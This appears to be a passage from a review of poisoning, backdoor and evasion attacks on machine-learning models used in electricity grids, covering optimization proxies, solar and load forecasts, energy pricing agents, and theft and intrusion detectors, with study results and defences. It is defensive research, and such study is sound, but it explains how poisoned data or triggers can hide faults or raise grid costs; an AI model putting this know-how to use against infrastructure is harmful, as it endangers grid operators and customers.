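A grid with two generators shows how LOOP-LC works. Generator A can produce up to 80 megawatts at \$20 per megawatt-hour, generator B can produce up to 60 at \$30, and the load is 100. Since B can supply at most 60, A has to produce between 40 and 80. LOOP-LC's network doesn't choose A's output directly. It produces a number $u$ between $-1$ and 1, and fixed formulas do the rest:

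$$P_A=60+20u,\qquad P_B=100-P_A$$

The cheapest schedule has $u=1$, which gives 80 megawatts from A and 20 from B, at \$2,200 an hour. At worst, poisoned weights could produce $u=-1$. The generators would then supply 40 and 60 megawatts at \$2,600 an hour, which is 18% more, but they would still meet the load within their limits. A poisoned penalty network, which sets both outputs directly, might schedule 150 megawatts from A and 90 from B.

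On a real grid, the neural network produces many such numbers, which together define a point inside a box. LOOP-LC uses a "gauge mapping" to stretch or shrink the box until its edges match those of the feasible region. It then calculates the remaining quantities from the equality conditions, as the formula for $P_B$ does in this example. Poisoning changes the network's weights but not these formulas.

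This design probably also explains much of LOOP-LC's small optimality gap. The attack was meant to cause excess generation, which LOOP-LC can't schedule because its total output always matches the load it receives. Agah, Li and Mohammadi suggest that the gap is also small because LOOP-LC calculates its training error after the conversion, so training can still correct the cost of the final schedule.

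DC3 also matches generation to load, so its violations were presumably of generator and line limits. With poisoned weights, it may start too far from the feasible region to reach it in ten correction steps. More steps might help, but they would take longer and could raise the cost.

LOOP-LC's guarantee does not cover evasion. If an attacker falsified the load at run time so that the two-generator proxy received 80 megawatts instead of 100, the proxy would return a schedule totalling 80 megawatts. This schedule would be feasible for the false load but would leave the real grid 20 megawatts short.

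### How far the results carry

An alteration of 75% is very large. Agah, Li and Mohammadi chose this limit because they reasoned that operators would notice values that had doubled or fallen to zero. They considered a 75% change hard to detect because most values in their dataset were much smaller than 1. But comparing total load with total generation might still reveal it. The two are equal in the DC model, so if the attacker left the labels unchanged, the altered loads would usually no longer add up to the generation stored with them.

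The size of the alteration may also explain most of the damage. If an attacker cut every recorded load by 75% and left the solver's answers alone, a model that learned the resulting proportion would schedule four times the generation needed. If cost rose in proportion to output, its optimality gap would be 3, in the same range as the penalty method's 2.2. The attack's formula leaves out how retraining changes the weights, so a better-designed attack might do similar damage with smaller changes. In this experiment, both the penalty method and DC3 became infeasible at every level of alteration tested, including the smallest.

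Agah, Li and Mohammadi did not run an evasion attack on the same proxies, so their experiment can't show whether poisoning does more harm than evasion. They write that poisoning can distort a network until it is retrained, but they did not retrain the poisoned proxies on clean data or measure how long the damage lasts.

They plan to repeat the work with the full AC equations, which include voltage and losses. LOOP-LC can't be reused there as is, because it relies on linear constraints. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, instead train each AC proxy network to reduce its worst possible constraint violation, then check the finished network mathematically. In experiments on grids of 57 to 793 buses, they were the first to verify all the operating constraints of large AC proxies. Their experiments did not involve poisoning, but such a check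 should catch constraint violations whatever their cause, as long as the attacker can't tamper with it. It would not reveal a schedule that is feasible but needlessly expensive.

### Attacks designed to raise costs

An attacker can also look for the forecast errors that cost the operator the most, even if those errors are small. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) proposed the first attack of this kind on inertia forecasts in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*. A grid's inertia comes mainly from the heavy spinning parts of conventional generators, which slow the change in frequency when a power station suddenly fails. Most wind and solar plants add little inertia, so operators increasingly need to forecast how much the grid will have.

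The attack raises the grid's operating cost while keeping the inertia forecast close to its normal value. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested it on the power system of Great Britain. Zhang and colleagues describe an evasion version and a poisoning version; the poisoning version alters some of the training inputs but leaves the labels correct. They report that changing the input forecasts of generation and load by 5% made the error in the inertia forecast only 2 to 3% larger than normal. An operator who tracked only that error would probably see nothing unusual.

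### GridTroj

Chen, Xie and colleagues compared both of these cost-oriented attacks with GridTroj, their backdoor attack on day-ahead forecasts of solar generation and other local resources. In each test, an optimizer uses the forecast to schedule a distribution network's equipment, and a simulation applies that schedule to the actual conditions. The objective gap measures how much worse the result is than the result of the best possible schedule made with perfect foresight.

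Chen, Xie and colleagues tested three tasks on four standard networks with 13 to 123 buses, using 200 scenarios for each combination. Voltage control sets transformers and other equipment to reduce power losses and keep voltages within limits. Economic dispatch minimizes the daily operating cost, using batteries and time-of-day prices. The third task combines the two and adds electric-vehicle charging. The table gives the average objective gap for each.

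| Task | No attack (Transformer) | Cost-oriented evasion (LSTM) | Cost-oriented poisoning (linear regression) | GridTroj (Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.873 |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| Combined task with vehicle charging | 0.031 | 0.140 | 0.166 | 0.278 |

Poisoning did more harm than evasion in all twelve combinations of task and network, and GridTroj did the most. But the attacks targeted different forecasting models, so their results are not directly comparable. The evasion attack targeted a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the cost-oriented poisoning a linear regression, and GridTroj a Transformer called PatchTST. Chen, Xie and colleagues give unattacked results only for PatchTST. Part of the damage attributed to the other two attacks may therefore come from weaker forecasting models that would have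 produced worse schedules even without an attack.

Comparisons on the same forecaster are more informative. In voltage control, two general-purpose backdoor attacks, which aim for a chosen forecast without considering its effect on the grid, produced average gaps of 0.462 and 0.599. GridTroj's gap fell from 0.873 to 0.522 when Chen, Xie and colleagues removed the part that selects errors for their effect on the grid. Choosing errors this way therefore made a large difference, regardless of how poisoning compares with evasion.

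The gaps for different tasks are also hard to compare because the objective in voltage control is power losses plus penalties for voltage violations, whereas economic dispatch counts the whole operating cost. A network could lose more money from an 18.5% rise in operating cost than from an 87.3% rise in losses and penalties. Under GridTroj, voltages in the voltage control task were outside their limits 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% without an attack.

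On clean inputs, the backdoored forecaster's average error was 4 to 16% higher than the unpoisoned one's, depending on the network. An operator might not notice the smaller increases. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data were little better than chance at finding GridTroj's poisoned data, but considerably better at finding the cost-oriented poisoning, which altered half of the training samples.

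In a case study on the 33-bus network, the triggered model predicted too much solar generation, so the schedule didn't charge the batteries enough in advance. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change. When the simulated operator could not reduce vehicle charging in real time, the optimizer found no feasible solution.

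These results are for days when the attacker supplies the trigger at run time, a second step that conventional poisoning doesn't need. Chen, Xie and colleagues call the backdoor persistent but did not test whether it survives retraining.

### Forecasts trained jointly by households

Federated learning also lets an attacker affect a shared model by poisoning one participant's data. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested this on 20 Australian households with solar panels. The models forecast each household's load, solar generation and net demand (load minus solar generation). The households trained the models in clusters of two, with one attacker in each.

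The attacker altered the energy readings in their own training data, either at random or with a neural network trained to find damaging changes. The table shows how much the neural network's largest alterations changed the forecast error for the honest households, relative to a federated model that nobody attacked.

| Forecast | Clusters of two | Clusters of five | Clusters of two, after local retraining |
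|---|---|---|---|
| Load | +45.7% | +1.1% | −11.2% |
| Solar generation | +131.4% | +35.4% | −1.9% |
| Net demand | +26.8% | +9.2% | −13.0% |

Solar forecasts may be the most exposed because the output of panels in the same region follows similar patterns, so a change that misleads one household's model also misleads its neighbour's. Load varies more from house to house. The 131% rise in solar forecast error covers two types of model. The error rose by 152% in a simple neural network and by 109% in one that combines several small specialised networks.

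In a cluster of two households, the attacker supplies half of the average that becomes the shared model. In a cluster of five, the attacker supplies a fifth, and the damage fell by well over half for every type of forecast. A real scheme with thousands of participants would dilute a single attacker far more, although an attacker might control many of them. The study also gave the attacker a substitute model trained on similar data. Some variation in the results is unexplained, as the error in net demand rose by 49% under a medium-sized attack but only 27% under the largest.

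Local retraining is a warm start, in which each honest household continues training the shared model on its own clean data. In all three types of forecast, it brought the errors below those of the unattacked model, probably because it also fitted the shared model to each household. Sievers and colleagues don't report local retraining without an attack, so one can't tell exactly how much damage remained, but it was probably little. The load error fell from 0.139 to 0.102 under random changes and from 0.169 to 0.103 under the neural network's changes.

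Another test used a backdoor that the time of day activates. The attacker altered only the training data for 10:30 to 12:30, which raised the error in honest households' solar forecasts for those hours by up to 48%. For load forecasts, the largest increase was 14%. The solar backdoor was not well hidden, because it also raised the error at other hours by 25%.

Unlike GridTroj, this backdoor needs no access at run time, because its trigger is late morning, which occurs every day. This also makes it easier to remove, because clean training data includes late mornings and contradicts what the model learned from the attacker. Local retraining returned the solar error in those hours to its normal level.

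### Poisoned energy pricing

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on an agent that sets electricity prices in microgrids, small local networks whose customers can have their own batteries. The agent learns from trajectories, records of the prices it set and what happened next. The attacker compromises a small fraction of the microgrid controllers and falsifies their trajectories so that the agent learns in the wrong direction.

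An agent of this kind estimates from each trajectory how to change its weights, then applies the average change. Suppose it has ten trajectories, each of which would move a weight by +1. If the attacker changes one of these to −4, the average drops to 0.5 and the agent learns at half speed. Changing it to −19 instead brings the average to −1, so every update makes the agent's prices worse.

In their experiments, Gunn and colleagues found that smaller changes slowed the agent's learning significantly, while larger ones made it operate at a loss. Customers paid more for energy and used their batteries less, and peak demand rose. As a defence, the researchers removed the trajectories with the greatest influence on the update. In the example, this would remove the −19 and leave nine genuine records. On a real system, it could also remove genuine records of rare events, such as a heat wave, because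 these can have an unusually large influence.

### Forecast error and operational harm

Sievers and colleagues measured forecast error, while Chen, Xie and colleagues measured what happened after an operator had acted on the forecast. Attacks that cause the same average forecast error can have very different consequences. Suppose an attacker can add an average error of 50 megawatts to a day's hourly load forecasts, and the operator keeps 600 megawatts in reserve. If the attacker lowers every hour's forecast by 50 megawatts, the reserve covers the difference. Lowering only the peak hour's forecast, by 1,200 megawatts, produces the same average error but leaves the operator 600 megawatts short.

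Scheduling also involves yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start another power station. A forecast just below the level that would prompt a start can leave the station off, so a small error near that threshold may matter more than a large one elsewhere. GridTroj exploits such differences in the effect of errors. In one comparison, its forecasts deviated less than those of a general-purpose backdoor but caused larger losses.

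Average error also doesn't measure whether errors cancel out. If forecasts for 100 households are each wrong by one kilowatt, the total is typically wrong by about 10 kilowatts when the errors are in random directions, but by 100 when they are all in the same direction. Poisoning a shared model could well push many forecasts the same way, and Sievers and colleagues warn that such biases would accumulate across the grid. They did not simulate this, so their figure of 131% applies to individual households' solar forecasts, not to a grid operator's costs.

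An optimization proxy's optimality and feasibility gaps are closer measures of operational harm because they describe the schedule itself, but they are calculated as if the operator carried it out unchecked. Checking a schedule against the grid's limits is much quicker than finding the cheapest one, and an operator could return to the conventional solver whenever a schedule failed. This check would stop many of the infeasible schedules from the poisoned penalty method and DC3. The schedules from the poisoned LOOP-LC would all pass, even though their average optimality gap had risen from 3.8% to 11%.

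## Experiments on theft, fault and intrusion detectors

An operator can check a load forecast against the next day's meter readings, and a schedule against the grid's limits. There is no similar check when a detector raises no alarm, because a missed theft or attack enters the records as normal behaviour. If those records later become training data, the detector's mistakes can poison the model that replaces it.

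### Thieves recorded as honest customers

Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, studied how electricity theft can corrupt a detector's training data. A utility trains its detector on customers' past meter readings and treats customers as honest unless it has caught them stealing. An uncaught thief's falsified readings therefore enter the training data labeled "honest". The thief has to tamper with a meter, but doesn't have to break into the training archive or even know that it exists. Takiddin and colleagues call this a data poisoning attack, although the thief may only want a lower bill.

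One study used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months and simulated six kinds of theft. Some reduce every reading by a constant or varying fraction, and one reports zero for part of the day. Others exploit time-of-day prices, for example by reversing the order of the day's readings so that heavy use appears in the cheap hours. The researchers then assigned falsified readings labelled "honest" to 10, 20 or 30% of customers.

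The best single detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a day's readings and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on honest customers, it reconstructs normal days well and falsified days badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests theft. If the training data includes uncaught thieves, the autoencoder also learns to reconstruct their falsified days, which reduces the error used to detect them.

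The table shows results for detectors trained on all customers together.

| Detector | Thefts caught, correct labels | Thefts caught, 30% of customers poisoned | False alarms, correct labels | False alarms, 30% of customers poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.2% | 66.8% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Autoencoder | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Average of three networks | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
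| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Takiddin and colleagues propose a sequential ensemble as a defence. It connects an autoencoder, a recurrent network and a final classifying layer in series. It lost only three percentage points of detection, while an ensemble that averaged the answers of three separate networks lost 13, about as many as the autoencoder alone.

Separate detectors for each customer did worse than a shared one. The largest fall in the study, from 79.1% to 62.0%, was in a random forest of this kind. Takiddin and colleagues explain that a shared detector has far more correctly labelled readings to learn from, even when the proportion of false ones is the same. In practice the difference could be larger than they measured. They poisoned at most 30% of each customer's data, but a customer who has always stolen electricity has no honest readings, and a detector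 trained only on that customer would learn theft as normal behaviour.

The poisoning levels are probably unrealistically high for most utilities. Takiddin and colleagues' detectors missed 6 to 20% of thefts even with correct labels. From this they infer that up to 20% of labels could be false, and they add the 30% level as an extreme case. But the miss rate is a share of thieves, not of all customers. If 500 of a utility's 10,000 customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, 100 thieves are labeled "honest", which is 1% of all customers. Even the 10% level, at which the autoencoder still caught 90.2% of thefts, would be realistic only if theft were very common or the utility rarely caught anyone.

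The rise in false alarms is also unexpected, because labelling thieves as honest should make a detector more lenient. The extra false alarms would make the poisoning easier to notice. Among 9,900 honest customers, the autoencoder's false alarms would rise from about 515 to about 1,820, and the inspectors who visited those homes would soon lose confidence in the detector.

### False measurements recorded as genuine

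The same research group later applied the idea to grid measurements. In *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023) consider falsified measurements that pass a control centre's bad-data detection, so the operator stores them as genuine and later trains a detector on them. As with theft, the attacker needs only the ability to falsify measurements, not access to the archive or knowledge of the detector.

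The researchers simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses, using ten layouts for each size. They trained each detector on seven layouts and tested it on two others, because a detector has to keep working when operators reconfigure the grid. The false data consisted of small changes to genuine readings and replays of earlier ones.

The proposed detector is a graph autoencoder. It treats buses as points and power lines as links between them, and combines each bus's readings with those of its neighbours before reconstructing them. A replayed reading may look normal by itself but not fit the neighbouring buses' readings at that moment.

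| Detector | 14 buses, correct labels | 14 buses, 30% poisoned | 118 buses, correct labels | 118 buses, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential ensemble | 82.8% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 78.0% |
| Graph network trained on both classes | 89.7% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Graph autoencoder | 93.2% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

The table gives the share of falsified measurements that each detector caught. The poisoning percentage is a share of the training examples labelled genuine. These examples make up the autoencoder's whole training set but only half of the set for a detector trained on both classes, so the graph autoencoder learned from a higher proportion of poisoned examples and still did better.

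The sequential ensemble lost only three points in the theft experiment but almost 14 on the 14-bus grid. The comparison is imperfect because the grid version flagged measurements by their reconstruction error and was also tested on unfamiliar layouts. Even so, a design that withstands false labels in one task may not withstand them in another. The graph autoencoder has not been tested on real measurements, so its resistance to false labels may not carry over to them.

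Across all the tests, the graph autoencoder lost at most 3.7 points, while the other detectors lost 9 to 29. The 29-point loss is weak evidence about poisoning because it comes from a statistical forecasting model that was already too inaccurate to put into service. That model, trained on a single 14-bus layout, flagged 59% of genuine measurements and only 49% of false ones before any poisoning.

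### An optimized attack on event classification

Unlike those two experiments, *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements* (Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad, 2021) involves an attacker who chooses the poison for its effect on training. Kamal and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of poisoning in power systems, the 2019 attack on load forecasting by Liang, He and Chen.

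The target model classifies disturbances on a distribution feeder by whether they began on the feeder or upstream. It uses real recordings from two micro-PMUs, which are phasor measurement units for local networks that typically report 120 times a second. A misclassification could send engineers to look for the cause in the wrong place. The training labels came from field knowledge and the utility's event logs.

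The classifier is a support vector machine, which compares a new event $x$ with the training events $x_i$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label of event $i$, $K$ measures how similar two events are, and $b$ is a constant. The sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted label. Training sets each $\alpha_i$, the weight that event $i$ carries, and the engineer chooses $C$, the cap on these weights. The attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and its training data, adds events that make the retrained classifier as wrong as possible on a separate set of genuine events. Finding those events is the nested problem that makes poisoning harder to calculate than evasion.

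Kamal and colleagues compared a radial basis function with a linear function as choices of $K$. With a radial basis function, similarity falls quickly with distance, so a few false events can change the classification of events near them. A linear $K$ gives a straight boundary, which false events can only shift or tilt. The linear version withstood poisoning better, although the radial basis function is preferable when there is no attack. A low $C$ can help further because it limits the influence of every training event, including the false ones. Vulnerability also depended on the inputs. Each classifier used two, and the most and least vulnerable pairs differed in only one input.

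In the main example, 16% of the 250 training events were poison. Kamal and colleagues tried to find them with a standard method that groups similar events and treats the rest as outliers, but it marked too many genuine events as suspicious. They had more success refitting the classifier 100 times, each time leaving out 40 events at random, and measuring how much of the feature space changed class. The largest change was 5.4% with the poisoned data and 1.4% with clean data.

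The method works because a poisoned boundary depends heavily on the false events and moves when some of them are missing. It needs a threshold, though not a list of correct answers. Kamal and colleagues could choose a threshold between 3 and 5% because they had both clean and poisoned versions of the data. A utility with a single archive of unknown quality would have to guess how large a normal change is.

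### Flipped labels and altered inputs on the same detectors

These early studies poisoned detectors but did not attack the same detectors at run time. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, from 2026, does both. It tests six conventional types of detector and two quantum ones, which run on a simulated quantum computer. It uses 78,368 recordings from a power-system testbed, 71% of them made during attacks.

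Flipping up to 20% of the training labels at random barely changed macro-F1. The largest average change was about 0.03, and repeated training runs already differed by about 0.02. Altering the inputs did far more damage. An attacker who knew the model lowered the macro-F1 of one quantum detector from 0.56 to 0.01 and that of a conventional support vector machine from 0.59 to 0.14. An attack that used only about 600 queries per recording lowered XGBoost's score from 0.62 to 0.09.

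The attacker optimized the changes to the inputs but flipped the labels at random, so these results do not show that evasion is more dangerous than poisoning. Random input changes of the same size as the optimized ones left the quantum detector at about 0.5, roughly the score of a random guess. Most of the difference between 0.56 and 0.01 therefore comes from the optimization, and the benchmark includes no optimized poisoning for comparison.

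Random flips are also an unusually mild form of poisoning. Suppose that a share $p$ of the recordings with a certain pattern of readings are attacks, and someone flips a share $q$ of all labels at random. The share labelled "attack" becomes

$$p'=p(1-q)+(1-p)q=q+(1-2q)\,p$$

If a share $p$ = 60% of such recordings are attacks and a share $q$ = 20% of labels are flipped at random, 56% still carry the label "attack". For any $q$ below one half, the more common label stays the same, so a detector with enough data would give the same answer as before. Uncaught thefts and attacks produce errors in one direction only, from "attack" to "normal". The share labelled "attack" then falls to $p(1-q)$, or 48% in this example, and the detector starts to treat that pattern as normal.

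The detectors' low starting scores further complicate the comparison. Before any attack, they scored between 0.47 and 0.63 in the altered-input tests, so randomly flipping labels could remove only the little they had learned. Altered inputs can push a score far below chance because they make the detector give the wrong answer almost every time. The quantum detector whose score fell to 0.01 also encodes the readings differently from the one trained on flipped labels.

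The way the researchers split the data may also have weakened the effect of the label flips. Almost half of the test recordings had a near-copy in the training set, usually a neighbouring row from the same file. When a few training rows carry false labels, similar rows with correct labels can outweigh them. The near-copies also inflate test scores when no labels are flipped. A well-tuned tree model that used all 128 measurements scored 0.905 when the test rows came from the same files as the training rows, but 0.594 when they came from different files.

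On the same data, heavy random sensor noise at run time lowered the support vector machine's score by 0.17, several times the drop that the flipped labels caused in any detector. An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify could do more harm, as Paphitis and colleagues' attack on a single class shows.

### A backdoor that hides faults

A 2026 backdoor attack by Jean and Kuniyilh makes a detector classify a fault as normal operation, without using false labels. The detector matches a stretch of readings to the written description that fits it best. Jean and Kuniyilh simulated overvoltages and voltage drops at every bus of the feeder and trained a second network to generate the trigger.

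Jean and Kuniyilh found that the attack was effective when 10% of the training examples were poisoned, and grew stronger as that share rose. An attacker who had taken control of capacitor banks or rooftop solar equipment could use such a backdoor to push the voltage outside its limits without setting off an alarm.

The backdoored detector's accuracy of 0.84 on clean data is an average over tests with 10, 20 and 30% poisoning, so it doesn't show how well hidden the backdoor was at 10%. Jean and Kuniyilh don't give a single success rate for the attack and tested no defences, so it is hard to tell how often the trigger would work on a real feeder.

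### Why a poisoned detector is hard to notice

Thefts, faults and attacks are normally rare, so a detector can miss most of them and still be right almost all the time. Suppose 100 of a utility's 10,000 customers are thieves. The table is a confusion matrix, which shows a detector's right and wrong answers. It uses invented numbers to compare a sound detector with one trained on data that labeled some thieves as honest.

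| Customers | Sound: flagged | Sound: not flagged | Poisoned: flagged | Poisoned: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thieves | 95 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| 9,900 honest customers | 99 | 9,801 | 44 | 9,856 |

The sound detector correctly classifies $95+9{,}801=9{,}896$ of the 10,000 customers and the poisoned one $40+9{,}856=9{,}896$, so both have an accuracy of 98.96%. The poisoned detector misses 55 more thieves but raises 55 fewer false alarms. A detector that never flagged anyone would be more accurate than either, at 99%.

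In Takiddin and colleagues' theft experiment, the damage was visible in the autoencoder's accuracy, which fell from 94.4% to 81.2%, in step with its detection rate, because thefts made up half of the test set. Theft is much rarer in a real customer base, so accuracy there depends almost entirely on how the detector classifies honest customers.

Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, and in the example it falls from 0.82 to 0.71. It also reveals the opposite failure: on the quantum benchmark's data, a detector that labelled everything an attack would be 71% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.415. But macro-F1 can rise while a detector misses more attacks, as it did for the random forest that Kamoona and colleagues trained on flipped labels. The share of real attacks that a detector catches is a more direct measure of missed attacks.

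To calculate that share, the utility has to know about the attacks its detector missed. If it inspects only the customers flagged by the poisoned detector, it finds 40 thieves and presumes that the 9,916 unflagged customers are honest. On those records, the detector has caught every known thief and is right 99.56% of the time, compared with 99.01% for the sound detector, so poisoning appears to have improved it.

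Inspecting unflagged customers at random would uncover some of the missed thefts, but slowly. Only 60 of these 9,916 customers are thieves, so 500 inspections would find about three.

A detector that fails by raising too many alarms is much easier to notice than one that goes silent. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* reports both failures, although it produced them by altering inputs, not by poisoning. The researchers set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of normal recordings. Under one attack, three detectors flagged more than 90% of normal recordings. A random forest went almost silent instead, with its detection rate falling from 66% to 1% while its false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. The type of failure depended partly on the threshold, and with a 5% limit the forest also raised too many alarms.

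A silent failure can also carry over into the next model. When the utility in the example next retrains, it adds 60 uncaught thieves to its archive as honest customers. With a sound detector, it would have added five. If these false labels make the new detector miss more thieves, the following archive will contain even more false labels. The experiments on theft and grid measurements trained each detector only once at each level of poisoning, so they do not show how quickly this cycle would develop or whether it would level off.

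## Is training data secure? The assumption behind the research gap

An electricity thief who hasn't been caught can poison a theft detector without access to the utility's archive. Yet much research on grid models treats training data as trustworthy. In their 2024 review, Agah and colleagues argue that researchers have studied evasion more than poisoning because of an "underlying assumption that model training is secure". If they are right, the field is overlooking a vulnerability. But how much less researchers have studied poisoning, and why, are separate claims that each need evidence, and the review's support for either is no stronger than its wording suggests.

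### What the review shows

Agah and colleagues wrote a short narrative review. They group papers by what the attacker targets (forecasts, grid operation or security software) and describe each paper in a few sentences. They don't say how they searched for papers or give a count of the literature.

The review discusses nine papers under evasion and eight under poisoning, so its selection shows almost no gap. At least two of the nine are not evasion as NIST defines it, because they change the grid itself rather than the data a model receives. In one, an adversary disconnects power lines, and in the other, it picks the equipment failures that would cost the most. The similar counts don't disprove the gap, since anyone comparing two literatures may choose examples from each, but a reader can't estimate the gap from this review.

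Agah and colleagues also observe that poisoning papers leave more applications unexplored and less often propose new defences. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024), a case study of software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small resources, likewise describes protection against poisoning as less investigated in power systems. It says very few works deal with both attacks together.

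The review gives less evidence for its explanation of the gap. It names no researcher who chose evasion because training data seemed safe, and it doesn't say who made the "traditional argument of secure centralized training" it mentions. A year later, Agah, Li and Mohammadi repeated the explanation more cautiously, writing that poisoning is less explored "partly" because training data is assumed to be secure. They cite only the 2024 review for this.

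### What other surveys count

Two broader surveys are better evidence that the gap exists. Five of the 34 papers (about 15%) that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed in 2024 mention poisoning in their titles, and a few others may involve it without mentioning it there. Zhang and colleagues summarise about thirty attacks on grid models in their 2023 review, and only a handful involve poisoning. The two surveys have several papers in common, so they aren't independent samples, but neither was designed to show that researchers had neglected poisoning.

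Neither count extends to 2026, when research on poisoning became much less rare. The GridTroj backdoor, the backdoor in a fault detector and the tests on households' joint forecasts all date from that year. In his thesis, Sánchez Collado poisoned models that recognise power-quality problems and models that detect substation intrusions. He also found that explanation tools, which show engineers which inputs most influenced a model's answer, can help an attacker poison data more efficiently.

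Research on evasion has continued too. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that most adversarial research on such systems still concerned evasion. Their finding covers more than the grid, because industrial control systems run factories and water works as well as power stations. Evasion studies probably still outnumber poisoning studies, although it would be hard to call poisoning overlooked now.

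Poisoning has been widely studied in machine learning generally. The 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues covered more than 100 papers, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, 2022) discussed poisoning's implications for AI regulation. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how the research has spread from older kinds of model to deep learning, federated learning and large language models.

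Neither grid survey compares poisoning's share of attack research on power systems with its share in machine learning as a whole. If the shares are similar, grid researchers may have inherited the imbalance from the wider field. An assumption that utilities' data is secure would help explain the imbalance only if the share were lower for grids.

### The case for trusting the archive

The assumption that training data is secure has some basis. Sánchez and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a utility collects field data at a data centre and trains its models there rather than on devices in substations. To alter the stored data, an attacker has to get past the data centre's access controls, whereas an evasion attacker may need only one exposed sensor or weather feed.

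Engineers can also spend days comparing training data, such as last year's records, with generation totals, customers' bills and public weather data, whereas a control room has to act on a live reading within seconds or minutes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a change to only one kind of data is easy to notice, especially in weather forecasts, which anyone can look up. They were writing about evasion, but an engineer can check historical temperatures in the same way.

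Delay is a problem for the attacker as well, who can't be sure when the operator will retrain or which records it will use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that an operator that detects the attack may discard the whole training set, which would waste the attacker's work. Many published attacks also assume the attacker has unusual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues criticise one attack on a false-data detector for assuming the attacker knows the entire training dataset.

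An attacker would also have to alter a lot of data. A two-year archive of hourly records has 17,520 entries, so corrupting 10% of them by falsifying live readings would take 1,752 hours, or 73 days.

An experiment by Ozbek and colleagues offers some support for this argument. They trained eleven anomaly detectors on normal data from a water-treatment testbed, so that each would flag anything unlike that data. They then contaminated the training data, either by adding attack records labelled as normal or by adding noise to genuine records. The contamination was 1 to 10% of the size of the clean training set. Four of the detectors remained relatively stable, and the noise had a limited effect.

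Contamination most degraded the detectors that score a record by its distance from its neighbours or by the density of records around it. This may be because such detectors flag an attack when nothing in the training data resembles it, and a few stored copies of the attack are enough to change that. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination, so a utility could not have picked a stable one from ordinary test results.

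These attacks were also fairly mild. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimize the false records against any detector or tamper with the data used to set alarm thresholds. An attacker who chooses influential records, such as those from heat waves, may need far fewer.

### Records that are false before anyone stores them

Access controls can stop someone from changing a record in the archive, but they can't help if the record was false when it arrived. Much of a forecaster's training data is old run-time data, which can't be more trustworthy than it was when collected unless somebody corrects it before training.

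The four-point forecaster from earlier sections shows how one false reading can be evasion on one day and poisoning later. Its correct weight is 10 megawatts per degree. On the four-degree day, an attacker makes the temperature input read 1. The model forecasts 10 megawatts instead of 40, which is evasion. The meters then record the true load of 40, and the archive stores it beside the false temperature, as (1, 40). When the operator next retrains the model on all four records, the weight becomes

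$$w=\frac{10+40+90+40}{1+4+9+1}=\frac{180}{15}=12$$

Every later forecast is then 20% too high. The two errors go in opposite directions because the false record pairs a mild day with heavy demand. An attacker who wanted low forecasts has partly undone their own work, but one who only wanted unreliable forecasts gets a second period of errors with no further effort.

Whether an evasion attack turns into poisoning depends on which temperature the operator archives. If the archive stores the forecast that the model received, the false value stays in the training data, but if it stores the temperature that a weather station later observed, the false value is left out. Published accounts of forecasting systems rarely include this detail.

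*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) simulated both kinds of attack on a system that learns from users' adjustments to predict their preferred set-points, such as a thermostat's target temperature. False adjustments altered the model, and their effects lasted until someone reset it. If the attack was still running when the model was reset, it poisoned the new model too. False energy prices misled the system only while the attack continued.

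This was a small system for ordinary users, not a control-room model, but it had no separate, protected stage for collecting training data. The attacker poisoned it through the same control that users adjust every day.

False records can also appear between the sensor and the training file. Ozbek and colleagues list the materials engineers use to build a training set: exports from historians (databases that log a plant's measurements), archived sensor readings, alarm logs, operators' annotations and the output of automated preprocessing. If an attack's recorded start time is a few minutes late, its first minutes end up among the normal examples. A missing label or carelessly merging two files can have the same result. None of this requires changing the running plant, and much of it could happen by mistake.

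### Data from outside the control room

Other training data comes from people and companies that the operator doesn't control. How much an attacker can alter depends heavily on the route.

| Source of data | Who could alter it | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' meters | A customer, or someone who exploits a flaw in one type of meter | One customer's readings, or those of every meter with the flaw |
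| Weather history | A vendor, or an intruder in its systems | One or more inputs in every record |
| Simulated examples | Anyone able to edit the files | The whole training set |
| Federated updates | Any participant | That participant's share of the average |
| Pretrained model | Its supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems | The weights from which the operator starts |

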